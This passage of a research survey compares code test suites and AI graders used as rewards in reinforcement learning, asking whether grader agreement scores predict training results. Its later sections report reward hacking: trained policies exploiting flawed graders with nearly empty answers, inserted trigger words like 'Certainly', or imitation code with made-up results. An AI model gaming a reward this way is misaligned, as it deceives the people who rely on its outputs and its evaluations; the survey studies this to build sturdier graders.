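Up to eight of the human programs compute the expected outputs, and the pipeline requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The tests cost about 23 cents per problem. The resulting dataset, HardTests, covers 26,600 problems.

HardTests (He et al.) compares its tests with those in two older datasets, TACO and CodeContests, on precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

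| Programs written by | Precision: TACO | CodeContests | HardTests | Recall: TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.0 | 51.6 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 70.2 | 61.8 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 89.6 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.7 | 93.2 | 75.4 | 89.0 | 96.5 |
| People | 81.5 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 86.3 | 93.0 |

Averaged over both older datasets and all four groups of programs, HardTests' precision is 11.2 points higher and its recall 11.0 points higher. The precision gain is largest for the weakest model's programs and disappears for human programs, where TACO's tests are slightly more precise. The HardTests paper attributes this to slow programs, which made up 30.0% of the models' wrong programs and 14.9% of the human ones. A test suite's measured quality therefore depends on whose programs it is used to check.

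The same model can also produce much better tests when it is prompted to write generator programs as well as small inputs. GPT-4o's ten small inputs alone had a precision of 42.4 on the 7B model's programs. Adding the generator programs raised precision to 79.2 and lowered recall by only 0.6 points. A benchmark in which models write individual test cases would not capture most of this difference.

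### Training on HardTests

He and colleagues used the tests as the reward in reinforcement learning and as a filter in rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, a model attempts each problem several times and is then trained on its accepted attempts. They describe a grader as optional for distillation, where a model imitates a stronger one. They ran no distillation experiment. The table gives results on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition problems. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten is.

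| Training of Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Imitating accepted attempts | 36.0 | 60.0 |
| Imitating randomly chosen attempts | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Imitating rejected attempts | 34.0 | 54.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

HardTests labelled all the attempts in the rejection-sampling rows, so those rows show only that accepted attempts make better training examples than rejected ones. They don't compare good tests with bad ones. All three versions ended with a lower pass@1 than the untrained model.

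The reinforcement learning rows do isolate test quality, because both runs used the same 5,000 or so problems and the same settings. HardTests led by 2.5 points on pass@1 and 7.6 on pass@10, or about three and eight problems out of 105. It is hard to know how much of this lead is luck. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated some of their training runs to measure how much scores vary. They estimate that two single runs of a 7B model must differ by about 2 points of pass@1 to be distinguishable on a fixed set of 302 problems. That estimate comes from a different setup, but it suggests treating gaps of one or two points in this literature as provisional.

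### Five test suites, one model

CodeContests+ and Klear-CodeTest, both from 2025, also built tests for reinforcement learning. They cover about 12,000 and 28,000 problems respectively, according to He and colleagues. CodeContests+ repairs the original CodeContests dataset. Chambon and colleagues cite figures showing that only 67.1% of the tests CodeContests had produced by altering existing inputs were valid, and that for more than 4,000 problems the tests rejected nearly every correct program. CodeContests+ has a language model write a generator and a validator for each problem, much as HardTestGen does.

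Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, compared CodeContests+ with HardTests and two other methods, though not with Klear-CodeTest. They also tested their own method, RobustTests, which builds tests around wrong programs:

1. A language model writes faulty solutions, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all.
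2. The model sees batches of these near misses and writes tests to break them.
3. A validator removes invalid inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs.
4. The pipeline discards every test that breaks none of the faulty programs.
5. It groups the remaining tests by which programs they break, then picks tests from every group.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on each suite, using about 3,300 moderately difficult problems with about 40 tests each. The published headline result used partial credit for RobustTests but not for the other suites. The table instead shows results with the same all-or-nothing reward for every suite.

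| Tests used in training | LiveCodeBench score |
|---|---|
| RobustTests | 67.8 |
| CodeContests-O | 66.2 |
| Tests written directly by a language model | 65.8 |
| CodeContests+ | 65.4 |
| HardTests | 65.3 |

HardTests, despite its large gains in precision and recall, did no better here than tests that a model wrote directly and checked against the reference solution. So the training benefit did not appear when another team trained a larger model. This doesn't refute the HardTestGen result, because Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the method, and the limit of 40 tests may have cut some of its hardest cases.

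The two best suites, RobustTests and CodeContests-O, both run candidate tests against actual wrong programs and use the results to improve the suite, while HardTestGen only has GPT-4o predict how a flawed program might fail. RobustTests also did better than CodeContests+ (66.9 against 65.4) when it only chose a more varied set from the existing tests. So at least part of the gain comes from catching different mistakes rather than from having harder or more numerous tests.

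Soundness, meaning that tests accept correct programs, mattered about as much. Removing the validator lowered the score from 67.8 to 66.0. The validator rejected around 30% of the generated tests, and a manual check found that about 10% of those it accepted were still invalid. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues gave full reward for passing every test and up to a tenth as much for passing some. This partial credit added 0.6 points with the validator and 1.2 without it, so reward design can make up for some bad tests.

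### Tests aimed at the policy's current mistakes

A fixed test suite can become too easy as the code model improves. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a code model and a test model against each other. The code model writes eight solutions to each problem. The test model reads each solution and writes suites of five tests for it. Its reward depends equally on whether the tests are valid and whether the solution fails them. The code model's reward is the share of tests its solution passes, including tests that earlier solutions failed.

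In one example, a program had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero. The code model's solution passed the original tests but listed the same set more than once when the input contained repeated numbers. The test model learned to try lists such as [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

The overall benefit was small. Averaged over three coding benchmarks, Code-A1 beat training on the dataset's own fixed tests by 0.7 points for a 1.5B model, 1.0 for a 3B model and 0.4 for a 7B model. Wang and colleagues describe the fixed tests as human-annotated, but the problems come from KodCode, and He and colleagues say language models wrote KodCode's tests. The comparison may therefore not involve human-written tests.

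Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether benchmark scores predict grader quality. They froze the tests from three versions of the 1.5B test model, trained a new code model on each set, and separately scored the test models on a test-writing benchmark.

| Test model | Correct tests | Mutation score | Product of the two | Code model trained on its tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
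| Untrained | 16.3% | 22.3% | 3.6 | 55.4 |
| Trained on examples | 14.8% | 29.5% | 4.4 | 56.2 |
| Trained by Code-A1 | 27.1% | 26.4% | 7.1 | 56.8 |

Neither accuracy nor mutation score alone ranks the three correctly, but their product does. This study gives modest support to the first view, since it is the only one of these studies to vary the test writer, score it on a benchmark and then train on its tests. It covers three versions of one small model, and doubling the product yielded a gain of only 1.4 points.

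In another of the team's experiments, however, the test model wrote only inputs and the reference solution filled in the answers. The test model's benchmark product fell from 7.1 to 2.4, below the untrained model's, but the code model trained alongside it lost only 0.4 points. Predicting outputs correctly matters a lot for a model's score on a test-writing benchmark, but it matters little for training when a reference solution can supply them.

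### Sound first, then discriminating

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, trained one model to write both code and tests. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a test whose expected output agrees with the reference solution. In the second stage, which begins once about 75% of its tests are correct, the test must also fail an incorrect program from the model's own recent attempts. The order matters because a weak model almost never produces such a test by chance, so the second reward alone gave a 1.5B model almost nothing to learn from.

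The study shows that practice at writing tests can improve coding. The 1.5B model went from 14.4% to 20.6% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 18.5% after the same number of training steps on coding alone. But the reward for writing code always came from the dataset's own tests, not the generated ones, so the study can't show that better tests make better rewards.

The tests were most useful for choosing among finished answers. The 7B model solved 37.0% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt. When it wrote 32 programs and submitted the one that passed most of its own tests, it solved 48.8%. Xu and colleagues derived a bound on how often this selection fails. Let α be the chance that a test's expected output is wrong, and δ the chance that a test is right and catches a given wrong program (for the wrong program that is hardest to catch). With N programs, at least one of them correct, and K independent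 tests, and with δ larger than α:

chance of choosing a wrong program ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² ÷ 2)

The bound is loose, and with 16 programs and 16 tests it is vacuous unless δ − α exceeds about 0.58. But it shows why both properties matter, and an experiment on TACO is consistent with this. When the 7B model chose among 16 programs, adding its own tests to the public ones raised the share of problems solved by 0.9 points after training for soundness alone and by 3.1 points after both training stages.

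Choosing among programs by a vote over many tests can still work when a few of the tests are wrong. But if a training grader requires a program to pass every test, one wrong expected output makes it reject every correct program. A test writer accurate enough for selection may therefore be too unreliable to supply rewards.

### What stricter tests cost

To train models that write fast code, Chambon and colleagues first strengthened the tests in CodeContests. They generated new tests and ran them on human-written programs that earlier checks had confirmed as correct or wrong. In a random sample of 300 problems, 257 received new tests. On those, the average share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.3% to 2.1%, but the share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 100% to 90%.

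The stricter suites score lower on VerifierBench's formula, the true positive rate minus the false acceptance rate (87.9 against 91.7), but they have higher precision. If a policy solved a quarter of its problems and its errors resembled the human ones, the stricter suites would reduce the share of rewards going to wrong programs from about 20% to 7%. We can't tell from these scores which measure matters more in training.

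Some of the lost programs had also deserved to fail. On one problem, the new tests removed 26 false acceptances and rejected three supposedly correct programs that turned out to have bugs. On another, they were so slow to run that only 12% of the correct programs still passed. Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered in steps:

- They drop a test if more than 20% of the correct programs time out on it, or if more than 40% crash or give another answer, with a limit on how many tests a problem can lose.
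- They relabel programs whose recorded verdict the remaining tests contradict.
- They drop the whole problem if it would lose more than 25% of its correct programs, or if more than 5% of the wrong ones still pass.

These rules removed 867 of 3,928 problems. Stricter limits would have made the verdicts more reliable, but they would also have removed the hard problems where the original tests had missed the most.

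Chambon and colleagues then trained three models on the same roughly 1,000 problems, with and without the extra correctness tests. CWM is a code model from Meta.

| Model | Own test problems: original tests | With extra tests | LiveCodeBench: original tests | With extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| CWM 32B | 69.8 | 71.5 | 56.4 | 55.3 |

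All three models improved on new problems from the same collection and declined on LiveCodeBench. Each decline is within the noise on its own, but all three models declined. The improvement may be partly specific to the tests, because the team graded solutions to the new problems with tests from the same generator as the training tests. Training with better tests helped the models pass that kind of test, but there is no sign of a wider benefit.

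The rule that turned test results into a reward had a larger effect than the tests. With the extra correctness tests and a set of large, slow inputs, the share of the 7B model's programs that were both correct and in the faster half of human submissions rose from 18.0% to 20.6%. Rewarding only correct programs that ranked in the top 30% for speed raised it to 31.3%, with almost no loss of correctness. When the reward instead added separate credit for speed, wrong but fast programs earned some credit, and overall correctness fell to 35.8%. Test-writing benchmarks don't cover the reward rule.

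### When the tests don't match the instruction

These studies used competition problems, which have precise statements, so there was little need to check whether the tests matched the instruction. That check is necessary for tasks made from pull requests. *The Verification Horizon* describes the Qwen team's quality filter, an agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. Some instructions fail the first check because they are only a few words long or refer to a private Slack discussion.

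The team compared the filter's decisions with human labels. The version that did best on alignment, which sees worked examples and the reference fix, had 100% precision and 83.1% recall on clarity, and 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall on alignment. This probably means that about a quarter of the tasks it passes as aligned are not. Alignment is harder to judge because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests require.

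Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The report plots these results without giving the size of the gains. Filtering changes which tasks remain as well as how trustworthy their verdicts are. Tasks that no attempt solved included far more bad ones, so filtering removes many tasks that would have produced no learning signal. The model might have improved because it wasted fewer attempts, even if wrong verdicts had done little damage.

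### Which properties SWT-Bench and TestGenEval capture

Four properties of tests run through these studies, and the two benchmarks capture them unevenly.

| Property | Evidence from training | SWT-Bench | TestGenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness: accepts correct programs | Removing the validator cost RobustTests 1.8 points | Checks one reference fix | Checks the supplied program |
| Discrimination: rejects wrong programs | A more varied choice of tests gained 1.5 points | Checks one buggy version | Mutation score, on planted bugs |
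| Coverage: executes the code | None | Change coverage | Line coverage |
| Alignment: checks what the instruction asks | Filtering helped on two of three benchmarks | Partly, since the model works from an issue | No, since the model works from the code |

Discrimination is the test property with the most support, particularly when the tests catch a variety of the mistakes a policy actually makes. TestGenEval's mutation score comes closest to measuring it, but that score uses planted bugs, which may not resemble a policy's errors, such as choosing an algorithm that is too slow. None of the studies relates coverage to training results. He et al. consider coverage a poor fit for reinforcement learning because it is defined for one program under test, and a grader has to judge hundreds.

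The evidence supports a weak form of the first view. Tests that are better at catching wrong programs also train better coding models, usually by one to three points. Most of these studies kept the same test-writing model and improved the procedure around it, so they are more useful for choosing a pipeline than for choosing the model that writes the tests.

Competition programming is also unusually easy to write tests for. Most problems have one correct output for each input, and Chambon and colleagues dropped many of the exceptions. Their 3,928 validated problems came with about 938,000 correct programs and 1.49 million wrong ones, or roughly 240 and 380 per problem. These programs let them find bad tests, measure both kinds of error and decide what to discard. A task made from a pull request usually has one known fix and one known bug, and a new task for an office agent may have neither.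 The builder has to imagine the other right and wrong solutions, which is the part of the work models did worst on in VerifierBench.

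## Does agreement with reference verdicts predict training results?

VerifierBench and Veritas score a grader by how often it agrees with known verdicts on attempts that existed before training began. This score is useful for training models only if graders with higher agreement also produce better policies. Testing this requires an agreement score and a training run for the same grader. In robotics, where papers rarely provide both, the survey *No Free Checker* found that agreement and training gains diverge most when the grader supplies the training reward.

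More studies cover language models, but their results conflict. Nearly all of them examine models that give the verdicts themselves, as judges or reward models. They test the benchmarks' assumption that agreement with reference verdicts predicts training results, but they don't show whether a model that writes graders well will improve training.

### Early doubts about reward-model accuracy

A reward model is a language model trained on people's preferences to score answers. Its accuracy is usually the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. However, *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that higher accuracy went with better results in code and mathematics when the reward model was used differently, to pick one of several answers a model had written.

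*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one benchmark could predict how well reward models select answers and how well they train policies. In the benchmark, a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. When the team trained policies with 17 of the reward models, the lowest benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some top scorers did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that rankings from three benchmarks were even less predictive,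 with rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 with the rankings after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. Suppose three answers deserve 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. These scores rank the answers correctly but barely favour the best one. In an experiment, the team shrank the gaps between a trusted reward's scores without changing its rankings. The resulting policy improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models, the best of which ordered only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly.

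This result is about training speed. When training went on long enough, the less accurate reward models stopped improving the trained model sooner, and some began to make it worse. Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in the experiment doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under GRPO, shrinking all the gaps between rewards in a group by the same factor would change nothing, but exact ties would still remove the training signal.

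### PRIME: a nearly straight line through five graders

The strongest evidence that agreement predicts training results comes from science and mathematics questions with a single final answer. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,530 solutions to college-level questions, and 18 experts labelled each one. A solution counts as correct only if both the answer and the derivation are right. One example uses the formula for a circle's circumference to find its area and still gets the right answer because the radius is 2. In a separate sample, about 17% of solutions reached the right answer through a wrong derivation. To keep the benchmark difficult, *PRIME* includes only solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave mixed verdicts over eight tries.

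Wang and colleagues then picked five graders of varying accuracy and trained two base models with each. The policy columns below are averages over seven other benchmarks.

| Grader | Accuracy on PRIME | Accuracy on the final answer only | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 65.9 | 67.7 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3 | 88.7 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
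| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 86.4 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 87.8 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7 | 89.0 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 90.0 | 41.7 | 47.1 |

The paper reports an R² of 0.937 for the 8B policies and 0.920 for the 14B policies. R² is the share of the variation in policy scores that a straight line accounts for, so accuracy on PRIME closely predicted the training results. But each line is fitted to only five graders. Recalculating from the published scores shows that the fits leave out Math-Verify, which trained a better 8B policy than two graders with higher accuracy. Including it would lower the R² to 0.59 for the 8B policies and 0.85 for the 14B policies. SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, is also an exception to the average results. The 14B policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B scored 31.6 on it, lower than the policies from the other four graders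 in the fit.

Reference verdicts that covered only the final answer predicted training results less well, with an R² of 0.55 and 0.44 for the same five graders. CompassVerifier checks final answers better than Qwen3-8B but is worse at spotting flawed derivations, and policies trained with it did worse. When GPT-OSS-120B rewarded correct final answers regardless of the derivation, the policies averaged 37.1 and 43.2, about four points lower than when it also checked the derivation. PRIME therefore supports using fixed attempts, but only with reference verdicts that cover what the training is meant to reward.

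### Twelve graders for medical, legal and financial answers

Results on rubric tasks are much less orderly. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 models as judges of medical answers and chose 12 to train policies. The policies were Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters for medicine and 8 billion for law and finance. Three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) supplied the reference verdicts and also scored the trained policies. All three agreed on 81.5% of the criteria in a test sample.

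The study measures agreement by F1, which combines precision and recall, here counted over individual criteria:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows seven of the 12 graders on HealthBench, the medical benchmark. The mixed set contains both ordinary and hard tasks.

| Grader | F1, mixed | 8B policy, mixed | F1, hard | 8B policy, hard | 1.7B policy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
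| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.33 | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

On the mixed set, Grok 4.20 agreed with the reference judges less often than GPT-OSS-20B did but trained a policy that scored nine points higher. Grok's reported agreement figures are the same on both sets in every metric, which may be a copying error, so it is uncertain how much lower its agreement was. In finance, six of eight graders trained policies that scored 0.45 or 0.46, though the graders' F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.80. GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.76 in finance, but the policy it trained scored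 0.38.

The weakest grader, LFM2 24B, gave the right verdict on about half the criteria. The 8B policy trained with it still improved slightly on hard tasks, but the 1.7B policy's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03, and its answers shrank to about one token.

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B are more troubling for anyone who relies on agreement, because they had the same F1 on both sets but very different training results. Gemma 4 26B trained some of the best policies in the study, while Qwen3 8B left all three sizes of policy worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues don't know why. Qwen3 8B was judging its own outputs in one of the three cases, but the other two policies also got worse. During screening, it also returned no verdict on 8.2% of the criteria, more than any other chosen grader, but Plesner and colleagues didn't test whether that was the cause.

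Based on the published hard-task scores, F1 accounts for 7% of the variation among the 8B policies when the grader Qwen3 8B is included and 67% when it is left out. Leaving it out would be hard to justify, because a developer who picks graders by F1 has no warning that it will fail.

Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so gaps of a few points may be due to chance. They measured agreement on only 20 or 40 tasks per domain. They conclude that always choosing Gemma 4 26B as the grader would have come within about one point of the best available grader on average, for roughly 1% of the price of grading with the reference judges. However, they picked it after seeing the training results, and wouldn't have picked it from fixed-attempt scores alone.

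Other studies disagree about how much the choice of judge matters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same base model with each of five judges, using the same rubrics, and HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. The lowest score was below the 0.307 of Qwen3-4B, the developer's own post-trained version of that base model. *QUBRIC* (2026) tried a 32B judge, a 235B judge and a leading proprietary model, and the policies trained with each were of comparable quality.

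### A good judge with the wrong checklist

A rubric grader can also fail because its criteria are wrong, which agreement on each criterion doesn't reveal. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) separated the two problems. The team trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions such as a length limit or a ban on certain words. A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, a judge checked each item, and the reward was the share of items satisfied. Simple rules can check these instructions exactly, so the team could measure the trained policies without a judge. The table gives their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, after 200 training steps.

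| Source of the checklist | Untrained policy as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | – | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True list of constraints | – | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The policy scored 73.9 before training and 87.2 after training on the exact rules. When the untrained policy was the judge, even a good checklist produced no improvement. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing the policy's own checklists with DeepSeek R1's added 7.3 points, while upgrading the judge and keeping the weak checklists added 5.9. With R1's checklists already in place, the better judge added only 0.7. A benchmark that supplies the rubric and scores the verdicts would not test the ability to write a rubric, which mattered most here.

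Agreement on individual checklist items didn't predict which judge would train the better policy either. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87.3% of satisfied items and rejected 71.7% of unsatisfied ones. GPT-OSS-120B was slightly worse, at 86.0% and 71.2%, yet it trained the better policy with all three checklists. GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate when the judges gave one verdict on the whole answer, so the ranking depends on whether a benchmark measures agreement on items or on whole answers.

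### Equal accuracy, different advantages

Because GRPO's advantages are relative to the group, what matters is whether the grader puts the attempts in the right order and separates them. A grader's accuracy on individual criteria doesn't determine this. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at a task with five equally weighted criteria, and the attempts really satisfy four, three, two and one of them. Two graders each make four mistakes in the 20 verdicts:

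- Grader 1 wrongly rejects one criterion and wrongly accepts another on attempt A, and does the same on attempt B.
- Grader 2 wrongly rejects two criteria on attempt A and wrongly accepts two on attempt D.

| Attempt | Criteria really met | Correct advantage | Grader 1: criteria marked as met | Grader 1: advantage | Grader 2: criteria marked as met | Grader 2: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
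| A | 4 | +1.34 | 4 | +1.34 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 3 | +0.45 | 3 | +0.45 | 3 | +1 |
| C | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −1.34 | 1 | −1.34 | 3 | +1 |

Both graders have 80% accuracy, an 80% true positive rate, an 80% true negative rate and an F1 of 0.8. Any score based on counts of right and wrong verdicts, including VerifierBench's, is therefore the same for both. But Grader 1 trains the policy exactly as a perfect grader would, while Grader 2 discourages the best attempt and encourages the worst. A third grader that made one mistake of each kind on every attempt would be 60% accurate but would still give the correct advantages.

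Real graders' mistakes won't cancel out as exactly, but ties are common and have a similar effect. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of eight answers in which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 are tied, so the scores don't show which of the six good answers is best. The paper compares judges that answer true or false for each criterion with judges that give a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training on ratings also produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though rating made the judge's verdicts less accurate. Most of the gains were small.

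A similar effect may explain part of a result that seems to favour agreement. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2026) added a small trained classifier to a 1.7B model to read verdicts from its internal activations. On fixed answers, this judge scored 0.835 on a version of F1, compared with 0.609 for an ordinary 8B judge. The policy trained with it also scored higher, at 0.643 compared with 0.594 for the policy trained with the 8B judge. But the 1.7B judge gave probabilities, while the 8B judge gave only yes or no, so the 1.7B judge's rewards would have had fewer ties.

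### Why the results differ

PRIME's graders gave one verdict per attempt, and that verdict was the reward. Errors couldn't cancel out within an attempt, so accuracy measures the training reward more closely than it would with a rubric. A rubric's reward is a weighted sum of several verdicts, but an unweighted F1 counts a mistake on a trivial criterion the same as a mistake on one that decides the ranking.

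Correlations also look stronger when the sample includes some very bad graders. On the mixed medical tasks, F1 accounts for 34% of the variation among the 8B policies when the collapsed run is left out, but only 8% when LFM2 is removed as well. PRIME tested graders ranging from a 4B model to a 120B model on deliberately difficult cases, so large differences in ability probably drove much of the trend. With Malik and colleagues' reward models, training results stopped improving once accuracy was decent, which fits the same pattern.

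Two graders with the same error rate can also make different kinds of mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Fixed attempts may contain few of these errors, because they don't come from a policy trained against the grader. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), further training raised a mathematics grader's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on fixed answers, but the policy trained with that grader was barely better than one trained with a rule-based checker. By contrast, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward from a grader with 92% agreement stayed close to that of a reference panel throughout training.

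Finally, the attempts change. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model that wrote the answers became stronger. The same grader rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Its average accuracy on a benchmark would therefore depend on which model wrote the answers and how hard the problems were.

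Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data and found that their accuracy ranking reversed between an existing dataset and the policy's own answers. The model trained on none of the policy's answers was the most accurate on the dataset (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's answers (58.7%). The model trained entirely on the policy's answers was the least accurate on the dataset (63.0%) and the most accurate on the policy's answers (66.0%). A developer could avoid this problem by testing graders on answers from the policy about to be trained, but those answers would represent only the start of training. In Plesner and colleagues' legal and financial runs, for example, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, so by the end the graders were scoring text quite different from the answers used to test them.

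### Setting a minimum score

On Plesner and colleagues' mixed medical tasks, requiring graders to reach at least 60% accuracy on fixed attempts would have removed LFM2, the only one close to guessing. It would have kept the other 11, including Qwen3 8B, whose policy collapsed. A minimum of 80% would have removed Qwen3 8B, but also Grok 4.20 and Gemma 4 26B, which trained the two best policies. A minimum of 77% would have removed Qwen3 8B (76%) and kept those two (both 78%), but a developer would have had no reason to choose 77% before seeing the training results. The gap between 76% and 78% is also too small to rely on with agreement scores from only 40 tasks.

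A benchmark of fixed attempts can therefore rule out very weak graders more reliably than it can rank good ones. A low score on VerifierBench should be taken seriously, particularly when the graders reject everything. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are about a point apart, which is far too little to show which would write better graders for training. Someone choosing among models at that level would learn more from short runs that train the intended policy on its own attempts, using a few graders from each model.

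## Do graders hold up when a model is trained against them?

Agreement scores come from attempts by a model that had no exposure to the grader. During training, the attempts drift towards whatever the grader accepts, including wrong attempts that it accepts by mistake.

Suppose a policy can't yet solve a task, but one attempt in 200 has a feature that makes the grader wrongly accept it. On similar stored attempts, the false acceptance rate is 0.5%, which would lower the grader's VerifierBench score by half a point out of 100. Now suppose each training step raises the odds of an accepted attempt by 10%. After 50 steps, 37% of attempts have the feature, and after 100 steps almost 99% do. The grader's code hasn't changed, but its benchmark score was measured mostly on the kind of attempts that the policy now rarely makes.

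### Better on stored answers, worse in training

Fine-tuning made the mathematics grader in *From Accuracy to Robustness* more accurate on stored answers, but a policy trained against it learned to earn reward with nearly empty or meaningless answers. The grader is a small model that rechecks answers rejected by a rule-based checker. After about 450 training iterations, the reward rose sharply, but the policy's accuracy as judged by GPT-4o did not, and it later fell steeply. The version without fine-tuning was less accurate on stored answers but caused no such collapse.

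The team then tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on various graders. The fine-tuned model accepted 35% of one kind, up from 21.7% before fine-tuning. Another grader, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% in the six main categories. When the team trained a policy with that grader, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

A fixed set of attacks correctly predicted that the fine-tuned grader would hold up when a policy was trained against it. The attacks were less informative about the grader before fine-tuning, which accepted many deceptive answers, but the policy never learned to exploit them. The team suspects that the policy was too weak to find these answers, in which case a stronger policy might find them.

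### Planted errors in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in an exact checker of sums and trained two small models against it. False rejections mostly delayed learning. Even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

False acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the policy stopped improving. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", one policy added the word to mostly sound arithmetic and levelled off below its normal performance. When the accepted word was "python", the policy wrote imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell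 to almost zero.

The team explains the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to attempts containing the pattern. If conditional advantage is positive, the pattern tends to accompany correct work, and rewarding it leads to a plateau. If it is negative and the pattern is already common, training tends to collapse. Rare patterns with a negative conditional advantage usually faded, so policies don't exploit every gap in a grader.

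Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that a checker accepted, so that it forgave errors on only one side of the right answer. The stricter checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but trained a worse policy, because it pushed answers consistently too high or too low. They conclude that neither error rates nor the true positive rate minus the false acceptance rate, the basis of VerifierBench's score, predicts such outcomes. This is a direct problem for benchmarks that score graders on a fixed set of attempts. However, the experiment used artificial errors on a single arithmetic task, so it shows that a checker with fewer errors can train a worse policy, but not how often this happens.

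### Correct, exploiting and rejected attempts

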